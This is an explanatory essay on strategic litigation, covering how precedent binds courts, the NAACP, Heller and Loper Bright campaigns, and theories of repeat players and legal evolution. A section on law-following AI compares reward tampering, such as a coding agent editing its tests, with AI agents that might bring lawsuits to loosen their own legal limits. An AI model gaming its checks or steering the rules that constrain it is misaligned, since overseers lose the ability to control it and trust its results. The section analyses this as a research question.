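# Strategic litigation as a way to change the law that binds AI developers and AI agents

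## What does it mean to change binding law through a lawsuit?

Strategic litigation, also called impact litigation, is the planned use of lawsuits to change a legal rule beyond the dispute at hand. Civil rights groups, trade associations, companies and governments all use it. This is possible because courts in many countries make law when they settle disputes. When judges must interpret a law to decide who wins, their interpretation can govern everyone who is later in the same position. A party that wants a different rule can take a suitable dispute to court and ask for one, without needing a majority in a legislature.

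AI companies are now both defendants and plaintiffs in such suits. Authors and artists sue them for copying works to train models, and some of the companies sue states to block laws that regulate AI. A newer and so far mostly theoretical worry is that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) might one day litigate, including over the rules that limit AI agents. How any of these suits could change the law depends on which courts make rules, whom those rules bind, and how a rule can change while the text of the law stays the same. The US federal courts are the main example here because much of the litigation happens there.

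### How a dispute becomes a rule

Most lawsuits don't make law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the parties usually agree about the rule and disagree about what happened, so the court only has to decide whose account to believe. Precedents come from cases where the parties dispute the law itself. A precedent is a past decision that later courts must follow or may take into account.

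Even then, only the holding, the part of the decision that was necessary to the result, binds later courts. Other remarks, known as obiter dicta, may persuade a later judge but are not binding. Judges rarely mark where the holding begins and ends, so lawyers argue afterwards about its limits, and often about how general it is. In a famous British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable although she had no contract with it. That rule could be read as covering only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can hurt someone if its maker is careless. A court's reasoning usually favours one level of generality, but sometimes it leaves the question open.

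In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a precedent is part of the law and not just evidence of it. Later courts have to follow it, even if the earlier court got the law wrong, until a court with the power to overrule it does so. A court can also make new law without making a mistake, because existing statutes and cases sometimes leave more than one defensible answer. A strategic litigant who wants a new rule may therefore need only an open question and a respectable argument.

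Later courts can still distinguish a precedent, which means declining to apply it because the new case has a relevant fact that the old one lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits: the new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one, and it must still produce the old result in the old case. Within those limits, courts can narrow a rule considerably by adding one exception at a time.

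### Which courts bind which

The federal courts have three tiers: 94 district courts, which hold trials; the courts of appeals above them; and the Supreme Court. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) offers one test for what a court must follow. Decisions of higher courts that cover its territory are binding. Everything else is persuasive, which means it carries weight only to the extent that its reasoning is convincing.

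Federal district courts are the lowest federal courts, so their rulings bind no other court. A district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case, according to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), reproduced by the legal research company Alexi. A Kansas court applied the point in a dispute over the search of a phone. The State relied on a 2007 ruling by one federal trial judge, and the court answered that such a decision was not binding precedent. A district ruling still binds the parties, so a judge's order that a state official stop enforcing a law takes effect at once. Other judges will also read the opinion, even though they don't have to follow it.

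The loser at trial normally has a right to appeal, and three judges hear the appeal. If they publish their decision, it binds later three-judge panels of the same court and every district court in the circuit (the group of states that the court of appeals covers). Only the Supreme Court, new legislation, or a rehearing "en banc" can then change the rule. In an en banc rehearing, the full court (or, in the very large Ninth Circuit, a bigger panel) reconsiders the question. The first panel to decide a question may therefore settle it for years across a wide area. The Ninth Circuit covers nine western states, including California, where most of the large American AI developers have their headquarters.

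The Supreme Court can correct any of this on questions of federal law, but it takes very few cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), it decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, out of 3,856 filings. The U.S. Courts counted 41,824 appeals filed in the twelve regional courts of appeals in the year to September 2025. Those courts published 3,420 precedential opinions, about one for every seven appeals they decided on the merits, so most appeals create no binding rule. Circuits can also disagree, since none binds another. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 appellate decisions from 2025 that opened or widened such a split and were still in place in July 2026. For a company operating nationwide, the same conduct can then be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

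Each state has its own court hierarchy. On federal questions, state courts must follow the US Supreme Court's decisions but need not follow those of the federal appeals court for their region.

### One word, three rulings

An invented example shows how much court rulings can change the meaning of a law. A statute requires every company that stores personal data to take "reasonable steps" to protect it. In the first case to reach the court of appeals, thieves have broken into a retailer's files by a method no expert had seen. The court rules for the retailer because it reads "reasonable steps" as steps against known threats. A few years later, hackers use a known method against a small clinic, which lacked a defence that hardly any clinic could afford. The court rules for the clinic, holding that a company need guard only against the known threats that most companies in its trade guard against.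 In the third case, a payroll firm lacked even the usual protection, but an outside auditor had checked its systems that year and passed them. The court rules for the firm too, holding that a company that relies on a clean audit has acted reasonably.

The legislature has not changed the statute, which still says "reasonable steps". Yet the three rulings have reduced the duty from roughly "do what a careful company would do" to roughly "get a certificate once a year", and none of them looks outrageous on its own facts. If the first defendant had instead been a bank that ignored a hole it knew about, the court might well have started from a strict rule, and the clinic and the payroll firm would have had to argue that it should not apply to them.

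Lawyers call a case a vehicle when they consider it as a way to put a legal question before a court. The retailer's case was a good vehicle for data-holding companies, and the bank's would have been a bad one. A test case is a lawsuit that someone brings, defends or continues mainly for the rule it may produce.

*Camreta* shows that a party can win a case and still have reason to challenge the rule it produced. An Oregon child-protection worker and a deputy sheriff had questioned a girl, without a warrant, about suspected abuse. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Constitution, but that the two officials were immune from damages because the law had not been clearly established when they acted. Although they had won, they asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the case because the Ninth Circuit's rule would govern later interviews. By then the girl had moved away and was nearly an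 adult, so the justices found the dispute moot and vacated the constitutional ruling without deciding whether it was correct. The Oregon Department of Justice announced in a press release, *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Important Ruling in Oregon Case* (2011), that the warrant rule no longer had any legal effect.

### Three ways a ruling loosens a constraint

The data-protection example is a case of narrow reading. The statute stays in force and the court decides that some conduct falls outside it.

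A court can also widen a defence. The prohibition still covers the conduct, but the defendant escapes liability for a reason the law recognises. Examples are the immunity in *Camreta* and fair use, the central defence in the American copyright suits over AI training. Judges do much to shape such defences. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, remark that some of the doctrines protecting officials may have a weak legal basis, but that judicial precedent firmly recognises them.

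The most drastic option is for a court to strike the law down. The court finds that a statute conflicts with the Constitution, or that a state statute conflicts with federal law, and refuses to enforce it.

How hard a ruling is to undo depends on which of these the court has done. If the court has read a statute narrowly, the legislature can rewrite it, and it can usually rewrite a defence that a statute created too. After a constitutional ruling, the legislature can't simply pass a law that does the same thing again. It needs a constitutional amendment, a differently drafted law or a court willing to change its mind. But even a narrow reading tends to last. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found only 65 instances between 1990 and 1998 in which Congress passed a law either to overrule an appellate decision or to write the court's rule into statute, so the number of reversals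 was lower than 65. The figures are old, but I know of no reason to think Congress has become quicker since.

Legislation mostly applies from a set date onward, but a court that overrules a precedent normally changes the law for the past as well. Conduct that everyone thought unlawful at the time can therefore turn out to have been lawful.

Any of these moves can backfire on the party that makes it. A company that appeals hoping for a narrow reading of the law may instead get a broad one that binds it and everyone else in the circuit.

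### Civil-law countries and the European Union

In some legal systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers cite past cases, but a court may justify its decision only by legislation and similar materials. This describes countries such as France or Germany better than the claim by Wayne and colleagues, written for American law students, that civil-law courts take each case anew without regard to earlier decisions. An earlier ruling is a good reason to believe that a reading of the legislation is correct, but it is not itself law. A trial judge who departs from the settled line of the highest court can still expect to be reversed, so test cases are worth bringing in these countries too, although a single victory counts for less.

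When a case in a national court of an EU member state turns on the meaning of EU law, the judge can pause it and refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and a court of last resort generally must. The answer binds the court that asked, and courts in all the member states treat it as authoritative. The parties may suggest a question, but the judge decides whether to refer it. Litigants therefore have less control than in the United States over which case is used to decide a question, but the ruling applies more widely than that of any American circuit court. The Court of Justice will probably settle the meaning of many disputed words in the EU's AI Act this way.

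### Agents whose limits are the law

So far the parties who want a rule changed have been people and organisations, but two ideas from AI research suggest there could be another kind.

The first is law-following AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, should refuse illegal actions even when their principal, the person or organisation they act for, requests them. The paper contrasts this design with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and treats the law only as a source of risk, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police stop. A law-following agent would refuse to break a law it is designed to follow even if doing so would be profitable and nobody would find out. The proposal does not cover every law, and it allows the agent to take some legal risk.

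The law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so strictly speaking they have no law to break. O'Keefe (2025) discusses this problem in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* and prefers that legislatures give agents duties of their own. Alternatively, "illegal" could mean "illegal if a human had done it" for an AI agent. A ruling in a case between two humans that doesn't involve AI would then change what the agent may do.

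O'Keefe and colleagues expect an agent to find the relevant law, reason about it and keep up with changes, including new court decisions, rather than rely on a fixed list of rules hard-coded by its developer. This is sensible, since an agent that knew only the law as it stood when it was trained would soon be wrong. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also see the law as more legitimate than a developer's own ethical code, because it comes from a democratic system and courts interpret it. But this approach means that courts keep changing the standard the agent must meet.

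The second idea is reward tampering. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well. A system tampers with its reward when it raises its score by changing how the score is produced, instead of doing the task better. For example, a coding agent scored on how many tests its program passes can raise its score by fixing the program or by editing the tests. If it edits the tests, the score no longer measures the program's quality.

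If an agent's limits are whatever the law currently requires, and lawsuits change what the law requires, then the agent can partly change its own limits without breaking any rule. *Law-Following AI* comes close to this problem in its closing list of open questions, where it asks what an agent that judges legality by predicting how a court would rule may assume about its own influence on the court. The paper would not let the agent count on bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence, committing perjury or talking the President into a pardon, but it does not mention an honest lawsuit with a well-chosen plaintiff among these. It separately raises the concern that such agents will have strong incentives to find gaps in the law and use them before lawmakers can close them. It also describes a scenario in which a single district judge's ruling changes the law for every law-following agent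 at once, which is far more reach than a district judge has today.

Whether an agent would gain from loosening its own limits is a separate question, and the comparison with reward tampering may be unfair. People who bring test cases are using the courts for one of their intended purposes, before an independent judge and usually against an opponent who argues back. A coding agent that edits its own tests faces neither a judge nor an opponent. It is still unclear whether an agent that chose cases to increase its own freedom of action would be more like those litigants or more like the coding agent.

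## How do organised campaigns choose their cases and arguments?

*Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education* (Tushnet, 2004) describes how a campaign's lawyers would ideally control each case from beginning to end. They would find a plaintiff whose story appeals to judges and whose facts raise exactly the legal question they want answered next. The loser at trial would appeal, and the higher court's ruling would then cover many more people. Tushnet, who wrote a history of the lawsuits against school segregation, thinks even that campaign seldom ran this way, though later campaigns took it as their model.

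The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) ran that campaign, which led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Two later campaigns came from the other side of American politics. A small group of libertarian lawyers brought *District of Columbia v. Heller*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2008 that the Constitution's Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep a gun for self-defence. In 2024 herring fishermen, represented by lawyers from groups partly funded by the industrialist Charles Koch's network, won *Loper Bright* and *Relentless*, which ended *Chevron* deference. Under that doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

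### Which rule to attack, and when

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the Supreme Court had allowed states to separate the races as long as both got equal facilities. The NAACP hired a lawyer, Nathan Margold, to find a way to challenge this, and his report confirmed its own surveys' finding that separate facilities weren't equal in practice. According to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *A Call to Secure Equal Educational Opportunities for All*, he advised the NAACP to move from small suits over resources to a federal campaign under the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises everyone the equal protection of the laws. Charles Hamilton Houston, who took over the litigation in 1935, adapted the plan to demand the equality that *Plessy* required, concentrating on law schools and graduate schools. Many Southern states had none for black students, so the inequality was hard to deny. A state that lost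 would have to build a separate school for a few students or admit them to the existing one.

The *Heller* lawyers looked for the worst gun law they could find. Washington, D.C., banned nearly all handguns acquired after 1976 and required people to keep rifles and shotguns at home unloaded and either taken apart or locked. Levy (2008), the lawyer who paid for the case, says in *Anatomy of a Lawsuit* that so sweeping a ban made it hard for the city to call its rules reasonable. He also explains why the team filed in 2003. Several liberal scholars had come to accept an individual right to bear arms, and in 2001 both a federal appeals court and the Justice Department had endorsed one. The appeals court's decision had also encouraged defence lawyers across the country to raise the Second Amendment in criminal cases. Levy's team feared that if it waited, one of those cases would reach the Supreme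 Court first, with an accused murderer or drug dealer as the face of gun rights.

Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia University, founded the New Civil Liberties Alliance to attack the doctrines that support regulation in general rather than individual regulations. In a 2024 Washington Post investigation, *How Billionaire Charles Koch's Network Won a 40-year War to Curb Regulation*, Jouvenal, Swaine and Marimow traced nearly $18 million from Koch-funded charities to the Alliance, which brought *Relentless*, and to Cause of Action, the law firm behind *Loper Bright*. Hamburger told them that donors don't set his group's agenda. Courts rule on a doctrine only in a concrete dispute, so the lawyers also needed a regulation to challenge. They chose one that made herring boats pay around $700 a day for the government's onboard monitors. The same doctrine applied to oil companies challenging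 pollution limits, but a fishing family facing that bill is a more sympathetic plaintiff.

Here too the timing depended on the judges. Hamburger said that a few years earlier nobody could have imagined the Supreme Court giving up such a settled precedent. By the end of 2020 President Trump had appointed three justices, two of whom, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, were known critics of *Chevron*.

### Finding a plaintiff

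The NAACP only occasionally had several good plaintiffs to choose from. Few black Southerners would volunteer, because a plaintiff had to put other plans aside and might face physical harassment. Tushnet mentions one candidate who couldn't find a job, planned to join the Army and withdrew. Those who did come forward had aims of their own. In Prince Edward County, Virginia, the families first wanted a new segregated high school. They agreed to demand desegregation instead, and their suit became one of those the Court decided in *Brown*.

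Levy and his colleagues had more choice. They looked for plaintiffs through friends, legal contacts, newspaper stories and letters to the editor, considered dozens of people, and chose three men and three women aged from their mid-twenties to their early sixties. They wanted law-abiding people who could talk to the press, had a real reason to fear for their safety at home, and believed in gun rights without being fanatical. The lead plaintiff was Shelly Parker, who had been threatened for organising her neighbours against drug dealers.

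The courts then dismissed Parker and four of the others for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury that a court can remedy. That left only Dick Heller, a guard who carried a gun at work and whose application to register a handgun for his home had been refused by the city. The case, which had taken five years of careful planning, survived because of that application, which Levy's team hadn't thought to file. Heller had applied because an acquaintance urged him to, and the team learned of it afterwards.

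The *Loper Bright* lawyers started with the regulation and then looked for people it would hurt. In 2019 attorneys from the Koch network attended a seafood trade fair in Boston to meet boat captains. Herring fishermen also have to register their boats, and the registers are public, so the lawyers could telephone them. Ryan Mulvey of Cause of Action confirmed in The New Republic's *Plenty of Fish* that his side had approached the plaintiffs. The article also says that people in the industry have many legitimate reasons to oppose policies that affect their business. The plaintiffs didn't have the money to go to the Supreme Court, but the lawyers worked for free.

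### Choosing the court

Levy gives several reasons why Washington was the right place to sue. The Second Amendment clearly limited the federal government, which has ultimate authority over the capital, but nobody knew whether it also limited the states. In a suit against Chicago, the lawyers would also have had to establish that it did. The D.C. Circuit had not yet decided what the amendment meant, while the other federal appeals courts had all rejected challenges to gun laws. If the D.C. Circuit disagreed with them, it would create the kind of split between circuits that most often persuades the Supreme Court to take a case. And because anyone can sue the federal government in Washington, plaintiffs from anywhere could use a victory there to challenge federal gun laws too. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit struck down the ban, and the Supreme Court took the case.

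A campaign doesn't always get the court it wants. The NAACP hoped to challenge racially restrictive covenants (clauses in property deeds that barred sales to black buyers) in California, where it thought its chances were good, but independent lawyers went ahead with cases in Michigan and Missouri. Thurgood Marshall had succeeded Houston as the NAACP's chief lawyer, and he and his colleagues needed what Tushnet calls serious political efforts to regain control of the litigation.

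Opponents of *Chevron* challenged the same regulation in two circuits. Cause of Action sued in Washington and the New Civil Liberties Alliance in Rhode Island. This unexpectedly allowed all nine justices to vote on the doctrine. Justice Jackson had heard argument in *Loper Bright* as a D.C. Circuit judge and took no part in it at the Supreme Court, but the Environmental Law Reporter's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* records that she took part in *Relentless*, the Rhode Island case.

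### Building the record and keeping the argument narrow

Appeals courts mostly accept the facts that the trial court found, so campaign lawyers prepare the trial with the appeal in mind. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), Texas had opened a separate law school instead of admitting Heman Sweatt to the one at the University of Texas. The university's school had 16 full-time professors and more than 65,000 library books, while the new school had five professors and about 16,500 books. The Supreme Court compared these resources, but it also counted things that a state can't buy quickly, such as the reputation of the teachers and the influence of former students. Texas therefore couldn't make the schools equal just by buying more books.

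The Court decided *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents* on the same day. The University of Oklahoma had admitted George McLaurin, a black doctoral student, but made him sit apart in the classroom, library and cafeteria. Although he had the same teachers and books as everyone else, the justices held that the separation itself damaged his education.

In the Kansas part of *Brown*, the trial court found that the black and white schools were about equal in their buildings, courses and teachers, and also that segregation harmed the black children. The finding of equality would normally hurt the plaintiffs, but it helped the campaign because the Supreme Court could no longer rule for the children by ordering Topeka to improve a building. It had to decide whether segregation was lawful when everything else was equal.

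Until then the NAACP's lawyers had won without having *Plessy* overruled. In *Sweatt* the justices expressly declined to reconsider it. Levy says his team modelled its incremental strategy on Marshall's. The team asked only for a working gun in the home and left machine guns and concealed carry in public for later cases. It brought only a Second Amendment claim so that the justices could not decide the case on another claim instead.

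Leaving out a claim can hurt the client, who might have won on it. Tushnet notes that a lawyer's duty to the client normally requires raising every argument that could succeed, unless the client agrees to drop some. This is one reason to recruit plaintiffs who want the legal rule as much as the lawyers do.

The herring lawyers also began with a narrow argument, that the federal fisheries statute didn't allow the agency to charge boat owners for monitors. A judge had dismissed their earlier suit over similar fees in another fishery because they missed a 30-day deadline. So this time, Cause of Action's director told the Post, they had "clients signed, complaint written, ready to go" before the rule came out.

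The fishermen lost in the lower courts. For the D.C. Circuit, Rogers (2022) upheld the fee because the agency had interpreted its authority reasonably, which was all that *Chevron* required. Judge Walker dissented and argued for a more limited *Chevron*. Cause of Action's lawyers cited him when they asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and they also asked whether the Court should overrule *Chevron* altogether. Their case was well suited to challenging the doctrine because they had lost under it. If the D.C. Circuit had struck down the fee as plainly unlawful, the fishermen would have been better off, but *Chevron* would have survived at least until another case challenged it.

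It's hard to tell when *Chevron* became the real target. Jouvenal and colleagues call the first aim of the suits "relatively modest", meaning the fee. But Hamburger had set out to attack doctrines like *Chevron* from the start, and in a leaked recording from 2022, an official of Stand Together, a Koch organisation, told colleagues that the Court was ready for a major change in regulatory law. The lawyers may well have wanted both and decided how much to ask for based on the judges' reactions.

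### One case after another

In hindsight, the NAACP's victories fit together neatly. In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the Court held that Missouri had to offer a black applicant a legal education within the state and couldn't instead pay for him to study law elsewhere. After *Gaines*, a state could still build a separate school, which *Sweatt* made very difficult, or admit a black student and keep him apart, which *McLaurin* stopped. By the summer of 1950, Southern states had almost no lawful way left to segregate graduate education, although *Plessy* was still good law. *Brown* then extended the result to public schools and held that separate schools are inherently unequal.

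Historians disagree about how much of the NAACP's campaign against segregated education was planned. *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education, 1925-1950* (Tushnet, 1987) attributes its success to the skill and dedication of people such as Houston and Marshall, and Tushnet later wrote that the details of the campaign do little to show that litigation strategies matter. Carter (1988), in a review of the book titled *The NAACP's Legal Strategy Against Segregated Education*, saw a single coherent course from Margold to Marshall. Robert Carter had argued part of *Brown*, so he knew the campaign from the inside and also had a stake in how people remembered it. The two views overlap, because the lawyers knew where they wanted to end up, but accidents and opponents largely determined which case came next.

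*McDonald v. Chicago* (2010) was the planned sequel to *Heller*. Alan Gura, who had argued *Heller*, asked the Court whether the Second Amendment also limits the states, and the Court held that it does. His team had avoided that question in *Heller* by suing in Washington, D.C. HuffPost's *We Didn't Want Some Montana Militia Man As the Poster Boy For* (2010) describes how he chose the plaintiffs through interviews by e-mail, by telephone and in person.

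### Allies and rivals

An amicus brief is a written argument to the court from someone who isn't a party to the case. In the 1940s the NAACP filed one in a California case about the segregation of Mexican-American children. Tushnet explains that amicus briefs appeal to groups because they can pick only the cases that raise their issue without complications, they have no obligations to the client, and somebody else pays for the cases that fail. Conservative groups later made these briefs a large part of their work. They also offered to take over cases that the Supreme Court had already agreed to hear. In *Heller* and *Loper Bright*, by contrast, the campaigners took on the expense of running a case from the first filing and used amicus briefs to support it.

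The Supreme Court received 67 amicus briefs in *Heller*, 47 of them for Heller. The National Rifle Association (NRA) gathered the signatures of 250 members of the House of Representatives and 55 senators for one of the 47. The Cause of Action Institute's *NOAA Moves to Rescind Industry-Funding Requirements for Loper Bright Fishermen* reports that supporters filed 14 briefs in *Loper Bright* while the justices were deciding whether to take the case and 44 after they had taken it. Briefs filed at the earlier stage can signal that a question matters to many people besides the parties. It is much harder to tell whether they change votes, which a count in a litigant's own press release can't show.

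Campaigns sometimes find targets in their opponents' briefs too. Defenders of *Chevron* had tried to alarm the justices by listing the regulations that might fall without it. Days before the decision, activists on a conference call discussed using those lists to choose what to challenge next.

Allies can also disagree about whether to sue. Washingtonian (2008) reports that Heller asked the NRA for help before he met Levy, and that it declined. When Levy and his colleagues consulted the association, it advised them not to sue, because they might win in the appeals court and then lose in the Supreme Court. Levy's team thought they had little to lose. Federal appeals courts covering 47 states had already rejected an individual right, and a defeat wouldn't affect the protections for gun ownership that 44 states had in their own constitutions or statutes. That was reasonable, but so was the NRA's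 caution, since the Supreme Court decided *Heller* 5–4 and a loss there would have been much harder to undo than a series of losses in lower courts.

Two months after Levy's team filed, the NRA sponsored a similar suit in the same court and asked the judges to combine the two, but they refused. The NRA's case still reached the appeals court first, and the judges put *Heller* on hold to wait for it. But the NRA had sued the Justice Department as well as the city, and the Department objected that none of the NRA's plaintiffs had applied to register a gun. The appeals court dismissed the NRA's case without addressing the Second Amendment, and *Heller* could proceed.

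Levy is not a neutral source, because he was on the *Heller* side. The same complaint appears in the ABA Journal's *A Shot at the Second Amendment*, but it comes from that side too. A reply in Cato Unbound's *The NRA and the Supreme Court* (2008) rejects the claim that the NRA was afraid of winning, and cites an amicus brief that urged the Court to hear a California gun case. The NRA said at the time that it was afraid of losing, and that fear explains most of what it did.

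### When to settle, moot or drop a case

Once a case is under way, the opponent can often prevent a precedent by settling or by not appealing. Donald Murray sued to enter the University of Maryland's law school in the 1930s and won in the state courts. Maryland didn't appeal to the US Supreme Court, so Murray got his place but the ruling bound no other state. Several early suits over the lower pay of black teachers ended in settlements. An opponent who fears the precedent more than the cost of settling has good reason to make an offer, and a lawyer can't properly reject a good one just because the movement would prefer a judgment. Similarly, the lawyers who campaigned against the death penalty in the 1960s had to accept a ruling that spared their client, even if it rested on a technical ground that would help nobody else.

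A case can also lose its plaintiff. After *Gaines*, Missouri set up a separate law school, and the NAACP prepared to argue that it was unequal. But Lloyd Gaines disappeared in 1939, and the NAACP had to drop the case. The Supreme Court didn't rule on a separate law school until *Sweatt* in 1950.

The *Heller* lawyers worked to stop Congress from repealing the Washington gun ban that they were challenging as unconstitutional. The NRA pressed for repeal while their case was moving through the courts. Repeal would have given Heller what he wanted, but it would also have made his lawsuit moot, meaning that no live dispute remained for the court to decide. Levy and his colleagues spent a lot of time on Capitol Hill opposing the bill, and with help they stopped it. Levy argued that a later Congress could bring the ban back, while a Supreme Court precedent would last and eventually matter in every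 state.

Something similar happened in the herring cases. The government stopped charging for monitors in 2023 and refunded the boat owners who had paid, The New Republic reported. But the rule remained, and the case continued.

### Winning an exemption or changing the method

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the fishermen asked the Supreme Court to consider two questions, one about the fee and the other about *Chevron*. The Court agreed to consider only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*.

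If the fishermen had won on the first question, herring boats would have escaped a fee and other fishing fleets might have gained an argument under the same statute, but drug safety, banking and workplace rules would have been unaffected. The answer to the second question affected all of these areas because it changed how judges interpret unclear statutes. Before 2024, a company that challenged a regulation often had to show that the agency's reading of such a statute was unreasonable. Now it only has to persuade a judge that another reading is better.

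Courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 decisions. Jouvenal and colleagues report a Bloomberg Law count of 26 appeals court rulings that cited *Loper Bright* in its first two months, of which the government won only four. The period is short, and some of the challenged regulations might also have been struck down under *Chevron*, so the count is better evidence of how quickly courts adopted the new method than of how many outcomes it changed.

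The Supreme Court sent the fishermen's cases back to the lower courts, and in July 2025 the Rhode Island judge upheld the fee again, this time without relying on *Chevron*. He found that Congress had expressly given the agency discretion to adopt measures it thought "necessary and appropriate", according to Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* (2025). The fishermen appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

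The fishermen may get rid of the fee anyway. In the spring of 2026 the head of the federal fisheries agency asked the regional council to revise the fee and perhaps withdraw it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026), written by the fishermen's lead counsel, notes that the official's letter relied on a presidential order about the seafood industry and didn't mention the end of *Chevron*. The fishermen's case changed how courts judge federal regulations across the economy, but two years later they still had no ruling that freed them from the fee.

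The choice between an exemption and a method came up in the other campaigns too. In *Heller*, Solicitor General Paul Clement, who represented the federal government, accepted that individuals had a right to bear arms. But he wanted courts to test gun laws flexibly, partly by asking whether people had adequate alternatives to the banned weapon, and he wanted the case to go back for more fact-finding. Levy was appalled, because under such a test even the Washington ban might survive, and the right would then protect very little. The Court struck down the ban but didn't lay down a general test. It did that only in 2022, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, when it told judges to compare modern gun laws with the country's historical tradition of regulation. (Sixteen years after *Heller*, Clement argued *Loper Bright* for the fishermen.)

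*Sweatt* won its plaintiff a place at one law school, but it also changed what judges had to compare when a state claimed that two schools were equal. This made every other separate graduate school in the South harder to defend, including those that no one had yet sued.

A new method is therefore more useful to a campaign than an exemption, but the campaign has less control over its effects. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* would remain precedents, so opponents can't automatically challenge those actions again. The new method also applies to agencies whichever party runs them. Many conservatives once liked *Chevron* because it restrained liberal judges, and Justice Thomas, who joined the majority in 2024, had written an opinion applying it in 2005. Courts have since used the new method in fields unrelated to fishing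 or business regulation. Alicea (2026), in *A Look At Loper Bright's Uneven Effect On Immigration Law*, describes mixed results in immigration cases.

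## Why can choosing which cases are decided change the law, even with neutral judges?

The campaigns for gun rights and against *Chevron* succeeded before judges who were already open to their arguments, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of cases contributed. In theory, the choice of cases can change the law by itself, even when judges have no preference between the parties. Courts decide only the disputes that somebody brings and nobody settles, and only those can become precedents. If one side has more influence over which cases reach a decision, judges who decide each case fairly can still produce rules that suit that side.

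### Repeat players and one-shotters

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides litigants into repeat players and one-shotters. An injured driver or a divorcing couple usually goes to court once. An insurance company or a tax authority goes again and again, has little at stake in any single case, and can plan for the long run. Most litigants fall between the two. Repeat players are usually richer, but not always. Galanter mentions alcoholics whom the police keep arresting and who know the courts well but lack the means to plan ahead, and wealthy criminal defendants who appear only once.

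Repeat players have several advantages. They write the contracts, know the court staff, and can lose one case without much harm. They can also "play for rules", which means litigating for the precedent as well as the money. A one-shotter cares only about the money, because it doesn't expect to be back in court, so a repeat player can pay it extra to give up a chance to make good law.

Galanter therefore expects repeat players to settle cases likely to set bad precedents for them, and to fight or appeal those likely to set good ones. Over time, precedent should shift in their favour.

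His best example comes from Stewart Macaulay's research on American car manufacturers and their dealers. The Good Faith Act let dealers sue a manufacturer that had treated them unfairly, and the courts had to work out what good faith required. A dealer who had lost his franchise wanted compensation, while the manufacturers wanted an interpretation that their staff could work with for years. To get one, they could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case that they could have settled for $10,000. They settled the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and took the others to court, so the courts interpreted the Act mainly in cases where the dealer looked bad.

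Galanter presents all this as conjecture and names some limits. Nobody can fight every case, and organisations act through employees who have their own interests. An insurance manager may take a large claim to trial because settling would look bad on his record, and a prosecutor may try a weak but famous case so that a jury takes the blame for the acquittal. Judges' training and opinions shape the law too, though only once a party has brought them a case.

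Later research finds that repeat players win more often. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* describes a large body of such work, much of which compares organisations with individuals. Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, replies that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing is the cause. His objection is fair. Organisations also tend to have better lawyers and more money, and they may have better claims, so comparing win rates can't separate these causes.

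### Why some rules return to court more often

Three years after Galanter's article, the economist Paul Rubin and the law professor George Priest each proposed that lawsuits could improve the law without any judge trying to. They wanted to explain why the common law might be efficient, as the legal scholar Richard Posner had claimed. In this literature, a rule is efficient if it maximises total wealth, regardless of who gets it.

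Rubin's model assumes that parties go to court when they have enough to gain from a different rule. Suppose a rule about sparks from trains costs farmers $10 million a year and saves the railways $6 million. If both sides are organised and expect many more fires, the farmers have more reason to attack the rule than the railways have to defend it. *Evolutionary Models of Legal Change and the Albrecht Rule* (1988) explains that this is true of inefficient rules generally, because the party they hurt loses more than the other party gains. The farmers will keep suing until a judge changes the rule, even if judges decide at random. After that, the railways would gain less from overturning the new rule than the farmers would lose.

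The result is different if the farmers sue one at a time, each over a single burnt field. Then only the railways have a stake in future cases, and Rubin's model predicts that the law will move in their favour whether or not this is efficient. If neither side expects to litigate the issue again, nobody has a reason to spend money on changing the rule, and it stays as it is. Rubin (1982) argues again in *Common Law and Statute Law* that the parties with a stake in precedent drive legal change, and that the rules they obtain may or may not be efficient.

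Priest's model works even if nobody cares about future cases, because it assumes that inefficient rules lead to more costly disputes. *An Examination of Variables Relevant to Models of Legal Evolution toward Efficiency* explains that when little is at stake, a lawsuit costs more than the parties could win, so the costlier disputes under inefficient rules may reach court more often. Judges then have more chances to replace inefficient rules than efficient ones, so efficient rules last longer.

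Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a field of law has many separate questions, and the current rule on each is either good or bad for a certain industry. Every year litigants challenge 20% of the bad rules and 10% of the good ones, and the judges decide each challenge by tossing a coin. So each year 10% of the bad rules become good and 5% of the good rules become bad. Over time, the share of rules that are good for the industry settles at two-thirds, whatever it was at the start.

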